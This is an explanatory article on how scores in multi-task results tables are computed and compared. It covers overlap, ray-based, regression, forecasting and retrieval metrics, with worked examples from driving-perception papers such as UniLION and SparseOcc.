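# Comparing scores across occupancy, regression, forecasting and retrieval tasks

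## What do the numbers in a multi-task results table measure?

A multi-task results table lists one neural network's scores on several tasks, usually with a column for each. These tables are common in computer vision and self-driving research, where a single network may have to find the objects around a vehicle, follow them over time, map the road and forecast where everything will move. The scores in different columns come from different calculations on different things, although most look alike because they are percentages with one decimal place.

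The networks in these tables have two parts. The backbone, which is large, shared and usually pretrained, turns raw input such as camera images into features, long lists of numbers that summarise the input. A head is a small network that turns those features into the output for one task. To judge the backbone, researchers often freeze it and train only the heads. *IronViT* (2026) does this for depth estimation and for semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel with a class. Some writers loosely call any backbone and head together a "classifier", even when the head outputs a distance in metres instead of a class.

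A model for self-driving cars will serve as the running example. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *UniLION*, combine laser scans and camera images from a car in one backbone, which produces a single map of features as seen from above. Each task has its own head on top of that map. They test the model on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes. For a lightweight version with a smaller image network they report five scores:

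| Task | Score | What counts as one prediction | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D object detection | 70.8% mAP | a box around an object | boxes that match a real object, against false and missed ones |
| 3D object detection | 73.6% NDS | a box around an object | mAP combined with errors in position, size, heading, speed and attributes |
| Tracking | 75.0% AMOTA | an object followed from frame to frame | missed objects, false alarms and swapped identities |
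| Map segmentation | 71.8% mIoU | a cell of the road map | overlap between predicted and true regions |
| Occupancy prediction | 50.2% RayIoU | a simulated laser ray | overlap, counted along rays through a 3D grid |

Occupancy prediction means predicting which cells of a 3D grid are full and what fills them. The versions that take several frames as input forecast motion, but the lightweight version does not. Liu and colleagues report the forecasting error as minADE, in metres. For the most capable version, it is 0.57 m for cars and 0.37 m for pedestrians.

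The third column of the table gives the prediction unit, which is what a metric scores as one prediction. Metrics also fall into families by how they work. Overlap metrics compare a predicted region with the true one. Error metrics average the distance between predicted and true values. Threshold metrics use a cutoff to classify each prediction as a hit or a miss, then count the hits. Ranking metrics depend on the correct item's position in an ordered list.

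Detection scores on nuScenes belong mainly to the threshold family. In *nuScenes* (2019), which introduced the dataset, a predicted box matches a real object if their centres are within a set distance of each other on the ground. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision (the share of predicted boxes that match) against recall (the share of real objects found), excluding the region where either is below 10%. The mAP averages this area over ten object classes and over matching distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. AMOTA is one minus the ratio of tracking mistakes to real objects, averaged over levels of recall.

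### Formulas

For one class, let $P$ be the set of cells that the head assigns to the class and $G$ the set that belongs to it according to the labels. Intersection over union, and its mean over $C$ classes, are

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|P\cap G|}{|P\cup G|},\qquad \mathrm{mIoU}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathrm{IoU}_c .$$

If a head marks 100 cells as walkway, gets 80 of them right and misses 20 other walkway cells, the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. The mean IoU across classes gives a rare class the same weight as a common one. For the larger version of UniLION, the map score of 72.3% is the average of six class scores, which range from 90.2% for drivable road to 64.4% for car parks.

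For $n$ predictions $\hat y_i$ of quantities $y_i$, the root mean squared error and the mean absolute error are

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat y_i-y_i)^2},\qquad \mathrm{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\hat y_i-y_i| .$$

Mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE) are both in the unit of the target. RMSE gives large errors extra weight because it squares them. For example, four predictions that each miss by 1 m have an MAE and an RMSE of 1 m. If three predictions are perfect and the fourth misses by 4 m, the MAE is still 1 m but the RMSE is 2 m.

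A motion forecast is a series of positions $\hat p_1,\dots,\hat p_T$. The average displacement error is the mean distance from the true positions, and its "minimum" form scores only the closest of $K$ candidate forecasts:

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\hat p_t-p_t\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{minADE}=\min_{k\le K}\mathrm{ADE}_k .$$

UniLION has no retrieval task, but many vision backbones do. *TIPSv2* (2026), for example, reports mIoU, depth error, angular error and retrieval scores for the same encoder (another word for a backbone). In retrieval, the system ranks a collection of items, the gallery, for each query. If $r_q$ is the rank of the first correct item for query $q$, then over $Q$ queries

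$$\mathrm{Recall@}k=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\mathbf{1}[\,r_q\le k\,],$$

which is the share of queries with a correct item among the first $k$ results. Some fields use the same name for the share of all relevant items that appear there.

| Metric | Unit | Better | Bounds | Chance level | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU, mIoU, RayIoU | none | higher | 0 to 1 | depends on how common each class is | 1 in principle |
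| mAP, NDS, AMOTA | none | higher | 0 to 1 | close to 0 | 1 in principle |
| RMSE, MAE | that of the target | lower | 0, no upper limit | none fixed; depends on the spread of the targets | 0, or the noise in the labels |
| minADE | metres | lower | 0, no upper limit | none fixed; depends on how far things move | 0, or the noise in the labels |
| Recall@k | none | higher | 0 to 1 | k/N, for one correct item in a gallery of N | 1, if every query has a correct item |

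Metrics that share a range of 0 to 1 can have very different chance levels. If a class covers a fraction $p$ of a large image and a guesser marks a random fraction $q$ of the pixels as that class, the expected overlap is about $pq$ and the union about $p+q-pq$, so the IoU is near $pq/(p+q-pq)$. This is 33% when both fractions are one half and 0.5% when both are one hundredth. In retrieval, *IronViT* ranks the full test sets of two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr30k with 1,000 images and COCO with 5,000. Random ranking would put the right image first for 0.1% of captions in Flickr30k and 0.02% in COCO. A score of 30% is therefore slightly worse than guessing for a class that covers half the image, but 300 times better than guessing on Flickr30k. For error metrics, the natural counterpart of chance is always predicting the mean of the targets, which gives an RMSE equal to their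 standard deviation.

The highest achievable IoU is also uncertain. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) points out that IoU does not compensate for disagreement between annotators. If two careful annotators' labels have an IoU of 0.9, a model that scores 0.9 against one of them may be unable to improve meaningfully. The paper also notes that IoU is undefined when prediction and label are both empty, so each benchmark needs its own rule for that case.

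### Scale types

According to one influential account, whether it makes sense to subtract, average or divide the numbers in a results table depends on the type of scale they form. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) distinguishes four types. On a nominal scale, numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts, so one may only count cases and find the most frequent label. An ordinal scale, such as a thermometer marked "cold", "warm" and "hot", adds order and permits medians and percentiles. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured, so one may also subtract values and take means and standard deviations. But zero on the Celsius scale is a convention, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, and the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as temperature in kelvin,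 has a true zero and permits ratios too. These rules follow from the principle that a conclusion should still hold when the measurements are expressed in another equally legitimate way, such as in centimetres instead of inches, the example in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996).

Mean IoU can fail this test. Many researchers report overlap as a Dice score instead, which for a single region equals the F1 score. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of metrics for medical data, gives the conversion:

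$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\mathrm{Dice}}{2-\mathrm{Dice}} .$$

IoU and Dice always rank models in the same order on any one region, but their averages can rank them differently. If model A has an IoU of 0.50 on each of two classes and model B has 0.20 and 0.84, B has the higher mean IoU, 0.52 to 0.50. Converted to Dice, A has 0.67 on both classes and B has 0.33 and 0.91, so A has the higher mean, 0.67 to 0.62. The winner depends on how far apart each formula places different degrees of overlap, and the segmentation task doesn't determine which spacing is right.

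Statisticians have disputed the typology for decades. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) object that it has no place for percentages, which are bounded at both ends and so don't allow even adding a constant. All five scores in the UniLION row are of this kind. They also argue, more broadly, that the typology's prohibitions do not work, because analysts who ignore them often get useful results. Stevens had already conceded this about averages of ordinal data, but added that such averages are wrong to the extent that the scale's steps are unequal. *On Measurement Scales* (2022) argues that the distinction between ordinal and interval scales is too coarse.

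Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, reports another objection, that a researcher may not care whether a result would hold under a recoding nobody uses. This is a fair reply to many textbook examples, but it is weaker for IoU and Dice because both are in everyday use.

Information retrieval, the study of search systems, has a similar dispute. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021) proposes mapping retrieval scores onto interval scales before averaging them, while Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, defends the usual scores wherever there is an outside reason for the value each result receives. Moffat also stresses that a number has a scale type only with respect to some attribute. The last kilometre of a cycling race is as long as the first, but it may tire the rider more. Similarly, an error of 0.4 m is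 twice an error of 0.2 m as a length, but the backbone that produced the larger error is not necessarily half as good.

### Three questions

A reader may use a results table to find out which of two models is better on one task, which is better overall, or which task a given model does better on. Each question requires a different amount of structure in the numbers.

The order of two models' scores shows which is better on a task, provided that both are tested on the same data with the same metric. The larger UniLION scores 72.3% on map segmentation and the lightweight one 71.8%, and any formula that rises with mIoU would rank them the same way. Other changes to the metric can change the order. In *nuScenes*, the camera-only detector MonoDIS beat two laser-based detectors at finding bicycles when a match required the centres to be within 2 m of each other, but lost that lead when a match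 required an IoU of 0.5.

The order of the scores can also sometimes settle which model is better overall. The larger UniLION beats the lightweight one on all five scores, so it comes out ahead however the scores are weighted. Usually, though, neither model leads on every score. Liu and colleagues also built the lightweight model with RWKV layers instead of Mamba layers. The RWKV version scores 0.1 points higher on both NDS and map mIoU, but 0.9 lower on mAP, 1.0 lower on AMOTA and 0.5 lower on RayIoU. They call it slightly inferior. That judgment is reasonable, but it depends on how points on different tasks are weighted. To reverse it, one would have to value a point of NDS or map mIoU more than twelve times as highly as a point of the other three.

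The exchange rate between tasks is harder to overlook when their units differ. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (Zhu, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compares its backbone, EUPE, with an established one called DINOv3. EUPE scores higher on a segmentation benchmark, with 52.4% mIoU against 51.8%, but its depth error is also higher, at 0.391 m against 0.373 m. On these two tasks alone, DINOv3 is the better backbone for anyone who cares more about a centimetre of depth error than a third of a point of mIoU. Zhu and colleagues count the segmentation result as a win and the depth gap as marginal, without stating a rate. Their table also includes scores near 1,375 on a benchmark of questions about images, which would dominate a plain average.

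Comparing one model's scores on different tasks requires the strongest assumptions, because the scores need a common unit and a common zero. UniLION scores 75.0% for tracking and 50.2% for occupancy, but reporting both as percentages doesn't establish either, so these scores alone don't show that it tracks objects better than it predicts occupancy. Suppose we rewrote every occupancy score $s$ as $as+b$, with $a$ positive. The order of models on occupancy would stay the same. In a comparison of models' overall totals, $b$ would cancel because every model gains it equally, and only $a$ would matter. In a comparison of one model's occupancy score with its tracking score, both would matter, and a large enough $b$ would make UniLION's occupancy score the higher one.

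Comparing each score with those of earlier models instead gives the opposite impression. Among the earlier systems that Liu and colleagues list, the best scores are 73.3% for tracking and 41.2% for occupancy. The lightweight UniLION beats these by 1.7 points on tracking and 9.0 points on occupancy, even though occupancy is its lowest score. But OPUS, the earlier system with the best occupancy score, uses only cameras. Laser scans directly measure much of what an occupancy head has to predict, so the sensor probably accounts for part of the nine-point lead.

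## How does the prediction unit change an occupancy or segmentation score?

UniLION computes its map score over cells seen from above and its occupancy score over laser rays, using the same overlap formula for both. Changing the unit or the averaging method can shift an overlap score by many points, even for the same model and test scenes, and can change which model ranks first.

### Voxels on a thin surface

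Most occupancy benchmarks count voxels, the small cubes that make up a 3D grid. Occ3D-nuScenes, the benchmark behind UniLION's 50.2%, divides the space around the car into 200 × 200 × 16 voxels, each 0.4 m across. Suppose a wall fills a single layer of voxels and a model puts it one layer too far away. The predicted wall and the true one have no voxel in common, so the IoU is zero, although the error is only 0.4 m. The model would also score zero if it put the wall 20 m away or missed it.

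If the wall is $w$ voxels deep and the prediction is off by $s$ voxels, with $s\le w$, then

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{w-s}{w+s}.$$

A one-voxel error reduces the score to zero on a wall one voxel deep, but by only a third on a wall five voxels deep.

Thin surfaces are common in this kind of data because the labels come from laser scans, and a laser only reaches the outside of an object. In their review *Vision-based 3D occupancy prediction in autonomous driving*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that the label for a car is often one layer of voxels around an empty interior, so a small depth error lowers the score a lot. They suggest filling in the objects, or counting a prediction as a match if it is within some distance of the label.

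The same thing happens in flat images. In *From Formulas to Protocols*, Pang and Zhao (2026) shifted a three-pixel-wide line by one, three and six pixels. The IoU was 0.50, 0 and 0, while the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between a point on one outline and the nearest point on the other, was 1, 3 and 6 pixels. Once the shapes no longer overlap, the IoU is zero no matter how far apart they are.

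### Why thick walls score well

Laser scans also leave gaps, and the labels mark many places that no laser reached as free space. Occ3D therefore uses a visibility mask to score only the voxels that the cameras can observe. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Fully Sparse 3D Occupancy Prediction* that this lets a model fill in every voxel behind a wall without lowering its score, because those voxels are hidden from the cameras.

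Suppose a model fills everything behind the surface it predicts. If it places the wall one voxel too close, the score counts one wrong voxel in front of the wall and the wall itself, so the IoU is 1/2. The IoU is 1/3 if the wall is two voxels too close, but zero if it is one voxel too far away.

A model that is unsure of the depth therefore scores best by predicting a thick wall that starts near. If the true wall is equally likely to be at any of three neighbouring depths, a thin wall predicted at the middle depth is right one time in three, for an average IoU of 0.33. A thick wall that starts at the nearest depth scores 1, 1/2 or 1/3, depending on the true depth, for an average of 0.61. But its surface is off by one voxel on average, compared with two thirds of a voxel for the thin wall.

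Models learn this behaviour if their training also leaves out the hidden voxels. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared two existing models trained with and without the mask. Training with the mask raised the mIoU of BEVFormer from 23.7% to 39.2% and that of FB-Occ from 27.9% to 39.1%, but FB-Occ's predicted road surface became thicker and higher than the real one. Part of the gain was real, because masked training also improved most foreground classes, such as buses and bicycles, under the metric that the paper proposes instead.

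### Counting rays instead

That metric is RayIoU, which imitates a laser scanner:

1. Cast a ray into the predicted grid and find the first occupied voxel. Note its distance and its class.
2. Do the same in the labelled grid. If the ray hits nothing there, leave it out.
3. Count a true positive if the classes agree and the two distances differ by less than a threshold $t$.
4. Calculate the overlap for each of the $C$ classes, then average over classes and over thresholds of 1, 2 and 4 m.

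$$\mathrm{RayIoU}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{t\in\{1,2,4\}}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{TP_c(t)}{TP_c(t)+FP_c(t)+FN_c(t)}$$

Here $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The rays start from eight positions along the car's route, so some reach surfaces hidden from its current position. Liu, Chen and colleagues also space the rays to balance near and far regions.

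Under RayIoU, the wall that was 0.4 m too far away gets full marks. Filling in the space behind it makes no difference, because the ray stops at the first occupied voxel. A wall that is 1.5 m off fails the 1 m threshold and passes the other two, so it scores 2/3. RayIoU computes overlap from whether each ray's depth error falls within a threshold, so it cannot distinguish a model with errors of 0.1 m from one with errors of 0.9 m.

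Liu, Chen and colleagues scored seven camera-based models both ways. SparseOcc, their own model, appears here in its best version:

| Model | RayIoU | Rank | Voxel mIoU | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseOcc | 36.1% | 1 | 30.9% | 6 |
| FB-Occ | 33.5% | 2 | 39.1% | 3 |
| BEVDet-Occ-Long | 32.6% | 3 | 39.3% | 1 |
| BEVFormer | 32.4% | 4 | 39.2% | 2 |
| BEVDet-Occ | 29.6% | 5 | 36.1% | 4 |
| SimpleOcc | 22.5% | 6 | 31.8% | 5 |
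| RenderOcc | 19.5% | 7 | 24.4% | 7 |

SparseOcc moves from sixth place to first. The other six methods stay in nearly the same order, and the top three on mIoU are only within 0.2 points of each other.

The same people designed RayIoU and SparseOcc, the model that ranks first on it, which is a reason to check how much of the reversal is due to the metric alone. The argument about the wall holds regardless of who makes it. But the table lists BEVFormer and FB-Occ as trained with the mask, which favors mIoU. Without the mask, both have a lower mIoU than SparseOcc, and FB-Occ's RayIoU rises to 35.6%, cutting SparseOcc's lead on RayIoU from 2.6 points to 0.5. Much of the disagreement between the two rankings therefore comes from models that were tuned to one of the metrics.

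Liu and colleagues report that the larger version of UniLION scores 47.2% at the 1 m threshold, 51.3% at 2 m and 53.9% at 4 m. OPUS, the camera-only system that was previously best, scores 34.7%, 42.1% and 46.7%. UniLION's lead shrinks from 12.5 points at the strictest threshold to 7.2 at the loosest, as one would expect if its laser scans mainly help with precise depth. Most of the points that UniLION still loses at 4 m must come from wrong classes or very large depth errors.

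### Pixels or objects

Segmentation scores can likewise count pixels or whole objects. Pang and Zhao drew pairs of equal squares, damaged the predictions in different ways and scored them with several rules. The object scores below treat each connected region as one object and average over all objects in the prediction and the label. An object with no match scores zero.

| Error in the prediction | IoU over pixels | Objects, matched if IoU exceeds 0.5 | Objects, best one-to-one matching |
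|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge one pixel wide joins the two squares | 0.994 | 0.000 | 0.331 |
| A gap one pixel wide splits one square | 0.979 | 0.400 | 0.596 |
| One square is missing | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The three errors rank in the reverse order. For someone measuring the area of farmland, the bridge is harmless but the missing square is a serious error. Someone counting cells under a microscope might prefer missing one cell in a crowded sample to having the software merge neighbouring cells throughout it. The choice of unit has to depend on the application, because the images don't determine which unit is right.

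### Pooling and averaging

After choosing a unit, an evaluator still has to combine the images. Suppose a model's prediction overlaps the label on 90 of 100 pixels in one image, and on 0 of 10 in another, where each total is the size of the union. Pooling adds up the pixels first:

$$\frac{90+0}{100+10}=0.82,\qquad \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{90}{100}+\frac{0}{10}\right)=0.45 .$$

The second calculation, the per-image average, weights each image equally, so it describes performance on a typical image. Missing a tiny object can lower this average as much as missing a huge one, whereas large objects dominate pooled IoU because it is computed from total area.

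Pang and Zhao treat a metric as a sequence of steps, from preparing the prediction to reporting a number. Averaging over images can happen at several of these steps, and its position doesn't matter if every later step is linear. The two results above differ because division is not linear. Some segmentation benchmarks also take a maximum, which is not linear either, by trying many confidence cutoffs for calling a pixel part of the object and reporting the best score.

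One experiment used four types of artificial prediction for 300 masks and compared their rankings under other scoring methods with the ranking from ordinary per-image IoU at a cutoff of 0.5. Pooling the images into one score left the ranking unchanged but greatly narrowed the gap between a well-balanced type of prediction and one that omitted small parts. Their per-image averages were 0.875 and 0.689, excluding images where both the mask and the prediction were empty, while their pooled scores were 0.970 and 0.936.

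Choosing the best single cutoff for the whole dataset reversed the order of 3 of the 6 pairs and moved an underconfident type of prediction from last to first. Choosing the best cutoff for each image reversed 4 pairs. These predictions are synthetic, so the experiment shows that reversals can happen but not how common they are among real models.

In *OVEarth-Bench*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) asked 49 models to outline things in aerial and satellite images from text descriptions. They report both IoU averaged over queries and pooled IoU. SegEarth-OV3 beats Sa2VA-Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 31.7% to 23.4% on the query average but loses by 24.4% to 44.7% on the pooled score. Li and colleagues prefer the query average because pooling favours success on large targets. The choice of average does not affect every comparison, since Rex-Omni, combined with a separate segmentation model, beats both models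 on both scores.

### Classes, masks and voxel size

Mean IoU (mIoU) also averages over classes, counting rare and common classes equally. Occupancy papers often also report a plain IoU, which measures only how well a model predicts which voxels are full. The two scores can rank models differently. In results that Zhang and colleagues collected for the SemanticKITTI benchmark, VoxFormer has a plain IoU of 43.0% and OccFormer 34.5%, but OccFormer has a very slightly higher mIoU, 12.3% to 12.2%. VoxFormer is much better at predicting which voxels are full, but that advantage disappears in the average over classes.

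Voxel size changes how much a given error in metres lowers the IoU. If a surface is one voxel thick and equally likely to lie anywhere within its voxel, a prediction that is 0.3 m off lands in the same voxel with probability $1-0.3/v$, where $v$ is the voxel size in metres and is at least 0.3. The IoU is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, so this probability is also the expected IoU. It is 0.70 for 1 m voxels and 0.25 for 0.4 m voxels. For 0.2 m voxels it is 0, because the prediction always misses. Driving benchmarks use voxel sizes across this whole range, so the same error can look minor on one benchmark and total on another.

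Several differences between benchmarks can combine to change a model's score. TPVFormer, a camera-based model from 2023, scores 28.3% mIoU on Occ3D-nuScenes and 11.3% on SemanticKITTI in the collection by Zhang and colleagues. *Foundation4D* (2026), which describes a newer driving model, lists TPVFormer at 7.8% on OpenOccupancy. OpenOccupancy uses the same nuScenes drives as Occ3D-nuScenes, but it has 0.2 m voxels and no visibility mask, so hidden regions also count toward the score.

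There is no fixed ratio between scores on these benchmarks either. MonoScene, an older model, scores 6.1% on Occ3D-nuScenes and 6.9% on OpenOccupancy, so TPVFormer's score is almost five times as high on the first but only about 13% higher on the second. Zhang and colleagues caution that the results they collected may come from different settings, which probably explains some of this discrepancy.

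### Imperfect labels and forecasts

All of these scores depend on correct labels. *UniOcc* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows a car that the labels cover only in part and that a model completes more realistically. Ordinary IoU counts the extra voxels as errors. *UniOcc* therefore adds checks that need no labels. One tests whether each predicted object has plausible dimensions for its class. Others test whether an object keeps its shape between frames, and whether the static background stays in place after correction for the motion of the car carrying the sensors.

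These checks can rank models very differently from mIoU. In the UniOcc tests, CVTOcc has an mIoU of 31.6% and Cam4DOcc only 13.6%. Yet Cam4DOcc's background is steadier (52.5% against 48.9%), and their cars are almost equally plausible in size. The checks work best alongside label-based scores, since a model could put well-proportioned cars in the wrong places and still pass the size test.

Forecasting adds time to the prediction unit, which becomes a voxel at a given moment. Wang and colleagues had the forecasting model OccWorld predict the next three seconds of occupancy grids from the previous three. On nuScenes, its mIoU was 66.8% for the present, 30.2% after one second, 21.7% after two and 18.1% after three. The average over the three future times is 23.3%, but including the present raises it to 34.2%, so readers need to know which times an average covers.

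Overlap also depends on the size of a moving object, so a forecast with a smaller error in metres can score lower. Suppose a forecast gets the speed of a car 4.5 m long wrong by 1 m/s. After three seconds the predicted car is 3 m off, and if the predicted and actual cars are both solid boxes, the IoU is 1.5/7.5, or 0.2. If the forecast gets the speed of a pedestrian half a metre wide wrong by 0.3 m/s, the predicted position is 0.9 m off after the same time, and the IoU is zero.

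Each scene also has only one recorded future. If a car could plausibly have turned either way at a junction, a model that predicts the turn the car didn't take loses the points for that car. The displacement metric minADE reduces this penalty by scoring only the closest of several forecasts, whereas IoU normally scores a single grid.

Newer systems have much higher reported scores over longer forecasts. One variant of *LO-World* (2026) keeps its mIoU above 43% throughout a six-second forecast. But the *LO-World* variants receive different information in advance, and one gets only the car's trajectory. A comparison with OccWorld's 18.1% would have to account for how much information about the future each model received.

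### Why 11% and 50% don't rank two systems

One version of Foundation4D, trained only for occupancy, has an occupancy mIoU of 11.0%, while the lightweight UniLION has a RayIoU of 50.2%. It would be easy to conclude that UniLION is more than four times as good. The two numbers differ in almost everything that affects an occupancy score:

| | Foundation4D | UniLION |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | voxel | ray |
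| Depth tolerance | none beyond the voxel | 1, 2 and 4 m |
| Voxel size | 0.2 m | 0.4 m |
| Sensors | four cameras | cameras and laser scanner |
| Test data | 99 internal clips | nuScenes validation scenes |

The metric alone probably doesn't explain a 39-point gap. Among the seven models that Liu, Chen and colleagues tested, switching from mIoU to RayIoU changes scores by about 5 to 9 points and lowers every score except SparseOcc's. The benchmark can matter more, as TPVFormer's drop from 28.3% to 7.8% suggests. The laser scanner also helps UniLION.

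Low scores are also normal on fine grids without a mask. For example, a fine-tuned Foundation4D has the top score in its own comparison on OpenOccupancy, at 18.1%. To rank the two systems, someone would have to run both on the same clips with the same sensors and score their predictions on the same grid and classes.

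## When can regression and forecasting errors be compared across targets?

Most regression errors have units, unlike overlap scores. Suppose two backbones each feed two heads that take satellite images of a forest and estimate its height in metres and its biomass in tonnes per hectare, respectively.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Height RMSE | 3 m | 4 m |
| Biomass RMSE | 40 t/ha | 38 t/ha |
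| Average, with heights in metres | 21.5 | 21.0 |
| Average, with heights in centimetres | 170 | 219 |

Adding an error in metres to one in tonnes per hectare gives a number with no physical meaning, and the choice of units implicitly sets how much each error counts. Switching the heights from metres to centimetres makes the same height error count a hundred times as much, which changes the model with the lower average error from B to A.

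Errors on different targets can be compared only after dividing each error by a quantity in the same unit as that error. The usual choices are the spread of the targets, the true value and the error of a simple forecast. Dividing removes the unit but makes the score depend on the divisor.

### R² and the spread of the targets

The coefficient of determination, R², compares the squared error with the variance of the targets:

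$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}=1-\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}^2}{\sigma_y^2},$$

where $\bar y$ and $\sigma_y$ are the mean and standard deviation of the targets in the test set. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than always predicting the mean scores 0. A worse model scores below zero, with no lower limit.

An RMSE of 3 gives an R² of 0.91 if the targets have a standard deviation of 10, but only 0.44 if the standard deviation is 4. A head that estimates tree height with an RMSE of 3 m could therefore have a high R² across a whole country and a much lower one within a single plantation, where heights vary less.

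Pooling test sets has a similar effect. For example, two plantations of equal size might each have a standard deviation in tree height of 4 m and an RMSE of 3 m, with trees averaging 20 m in one and 40 m in the other. R² is 0.44 in each. Pooling them raises the variance to 16 + 100 = 116 and R² to 0.92, most of which comes from distinguishing the tall plantation from the short one.

*CityRep* (2026), a benchmark of eleven ways to represent places in a city as lists of numbers, uses R² as its main metric for six regression tasks, including population, economic output and land surface temperature. It divides each city into a 10 × 10 grid of blocks and tests on blocks left out of training. If those blocks have a narrow range of values, a moderate error can produce a very low or negative R², so the benchmark also reports MAE and RMSE.

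The choice of test blocks can also change the errors. With a finer 20 × 20 grid, the average R² for land surface temperature rises from 0.51 to 0.61 for AlphaEarth, a large model pretrained on satellite data. For a simple encoding of each place's coordinates, it rises from 0.38 to 0.72, which puts the simple method ahead. Smaller blocks leave test points closer to training points, and temperature changes smoothly enough that nearby values predict it well.

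On a single test set, R² ranks models in the same order as RMSE because its denominator is the same for every model. R² becomes ambiguous when someone compares or averages it across test sets.

### Correlation

The Pearson correlation $r$ between predictions and targets also has no unit. It measures how closely a plot of predictions against targets follows any rising straight line. Adding a constant to every prediction, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change $r$.

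Suppose three trees are 10, 20 and 30 m tall and a model predicts 25, 45 and 65 m. Each prediction is twice the true height plus 5 m, so the correlation is a perfect 1. The RMSE is 26 m and R² is −9.4. The exact relation between the two scores is

$$R^2=r^2-\left(\frac{\sigma_{\hat y}}{\sigma_y}-r\right)^2-\left(\frac{\bar{\hat y}-\bar y}{\sigma_y}\right)^2 .$$

The second term penalizes predictions that vary too much or too little, and the third penalizes predictions that are too high or too low on average. Correlation omits both. It is a reasonable score if users only want to know which trees are tallest, or if they will recalibrate the predictions on local measurements. It is a poor choice for someone who needs the height of a particular tree. Like R², correlation also depends on the spread of the targets, since errors of the same size lower it more when the targets span a narrow range.

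### Depth and height within a factor of 1.25

Work on depth and height estimation often divides by the true value instead, then counts hits. The score $\delta_1$ is the share of pixels whose prediction is within a factor of 1.25 of the truth:

$$\delta_1=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\!\left[\max\!\left(\frac{\hat y_i}{y_i},\frac{y_i}{\hat y_i}\right)<1.25\right].$$

For a building 10 m tall, any prediction between 8 and 12.5 m is a hit. For a building 100 m tall, the range is 80 to 125 m. Overestimating the 10 m building by 3 m is therefore a miss, while overestimating the 100 m building by 20 m is a hit. The tolerance is very small for heights near zero, so a prediction of 0.2 m for a 0.1 m kerb is a miss.

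Counting the predictions that fall within a cutoff ignores how far off each one is. If every object is 10 m tall and model A predicts 12 m each time, its $\delta_1$ is 100% and its MAE is 2 m. If model B is exactly right half the time and predicts 13 m otherwise, its $\delta_1$ is 50% but its MAE is lower, at 1.5 m. With a cutoff of 1.35, both models would score 100%.

$\delta_1$ is a percentage, so it is easy to combine with other percentages. *UniFlow-RS* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2026) trains one model for six tasks on aerial and satellite images. To compare versions of the model, it averages $\delta_1$ for height with IoU and mIoU for segmentation and mAP for detection. The final version averages 69.35%, including 73.31% for height. The paper also tests height on a second dataset, Potsdam, but leaves that result out of the average because the usual metric there is RMSE in metres. Whether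 a height result counts therefore depends on its metric, even though converting five points of $\delta_1$ to mIoU is no more obvious than converting half a metre of RMSE.

### Motion forecasts

Displacement errors for moving objects depend heavily on the horizon, which is how far ahead the model forecasts, so they aren't necessarily comparable even though they are all in metres. A constant speed error of 0.5 m/s gives an average displacement error of about 0.75 m over three seconds and 1.5 m over six. If the acceleration is wrong, the position error grows with the square of the time.

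The number of guesses matters as well. Because minADE keeps only the best of $K$ candidates, adding one can lower the score or leave it alone but can never raise it. Suppose a model draws its candidates at random, and the average displacement error of each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 3 m. The expected minimum is then $3/(K+1)$ metres:

| Candidates | Expected minADE |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 m |
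| 5 | 0.50 m |
| 10 | 0.27 m |

The individual forecasts are no better in the last row than in the first. minADE also ignores the quality of every forecast except the best one, and whether the model ranked that forecast as the most likely. This information matters when a car has to brake for one of ten predicted futures. Two minADE figures are comparable only if the horizon and $K$ are the same.

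A lower forecasting error for one kind of object doesn't necessarily mean better forecasts, because different kinds of object move different distances. Over six seconds, a forecast that leaves everything where it is would have an average error of 30 m for a car moving at 10 m/s and 4.2 m for a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s. UniLION's minADE is lower for pedestrians than for cars, but relative to this baseline its car forecasts would be better. That advantage shrinks if many of the cars are parked, because the baseline is then accurate for those cars.

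### Errors relative to a simple forecast

Relative mean absolute error applies the same idea systematically. It divides the model's error by that of a simple reference forecast $\tilde y_i$ for the same cases:

$$\mathrm{RelMAE}=\frac{\sum_i|\hat y_i-y_i|}{\sum_i|\tilde y_i-y_i|}.$$

A RelMAE below 1 means the model's average error is smaller than the reference's. If a model's forecasts of tomorrow's temperature are off by 2 °C on average, its RelMAE is 0.5 in a place where the temperature typically changes by 4 °C from one day to the next, and 2 in a place where it typically changes by only 1 °C.

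*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) uses this metric to test 13 large language models on data from six surveys of US households. Of its 32 tasks, 18 have a numerical answer, such as a household's spending, earnings or expected inflation. For ordinary tasks, the reference is the household's most recent answer. For tasks about a policy or an economic shock, the reference is that the household does not respond to the policy or shock.

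| Model | Mean RelMAE, 18 numeric tasks |
|---|---|
| XGBoost, trained separately on each task | 0.811 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.878 |
| GPT-6 astra | 0.915 |
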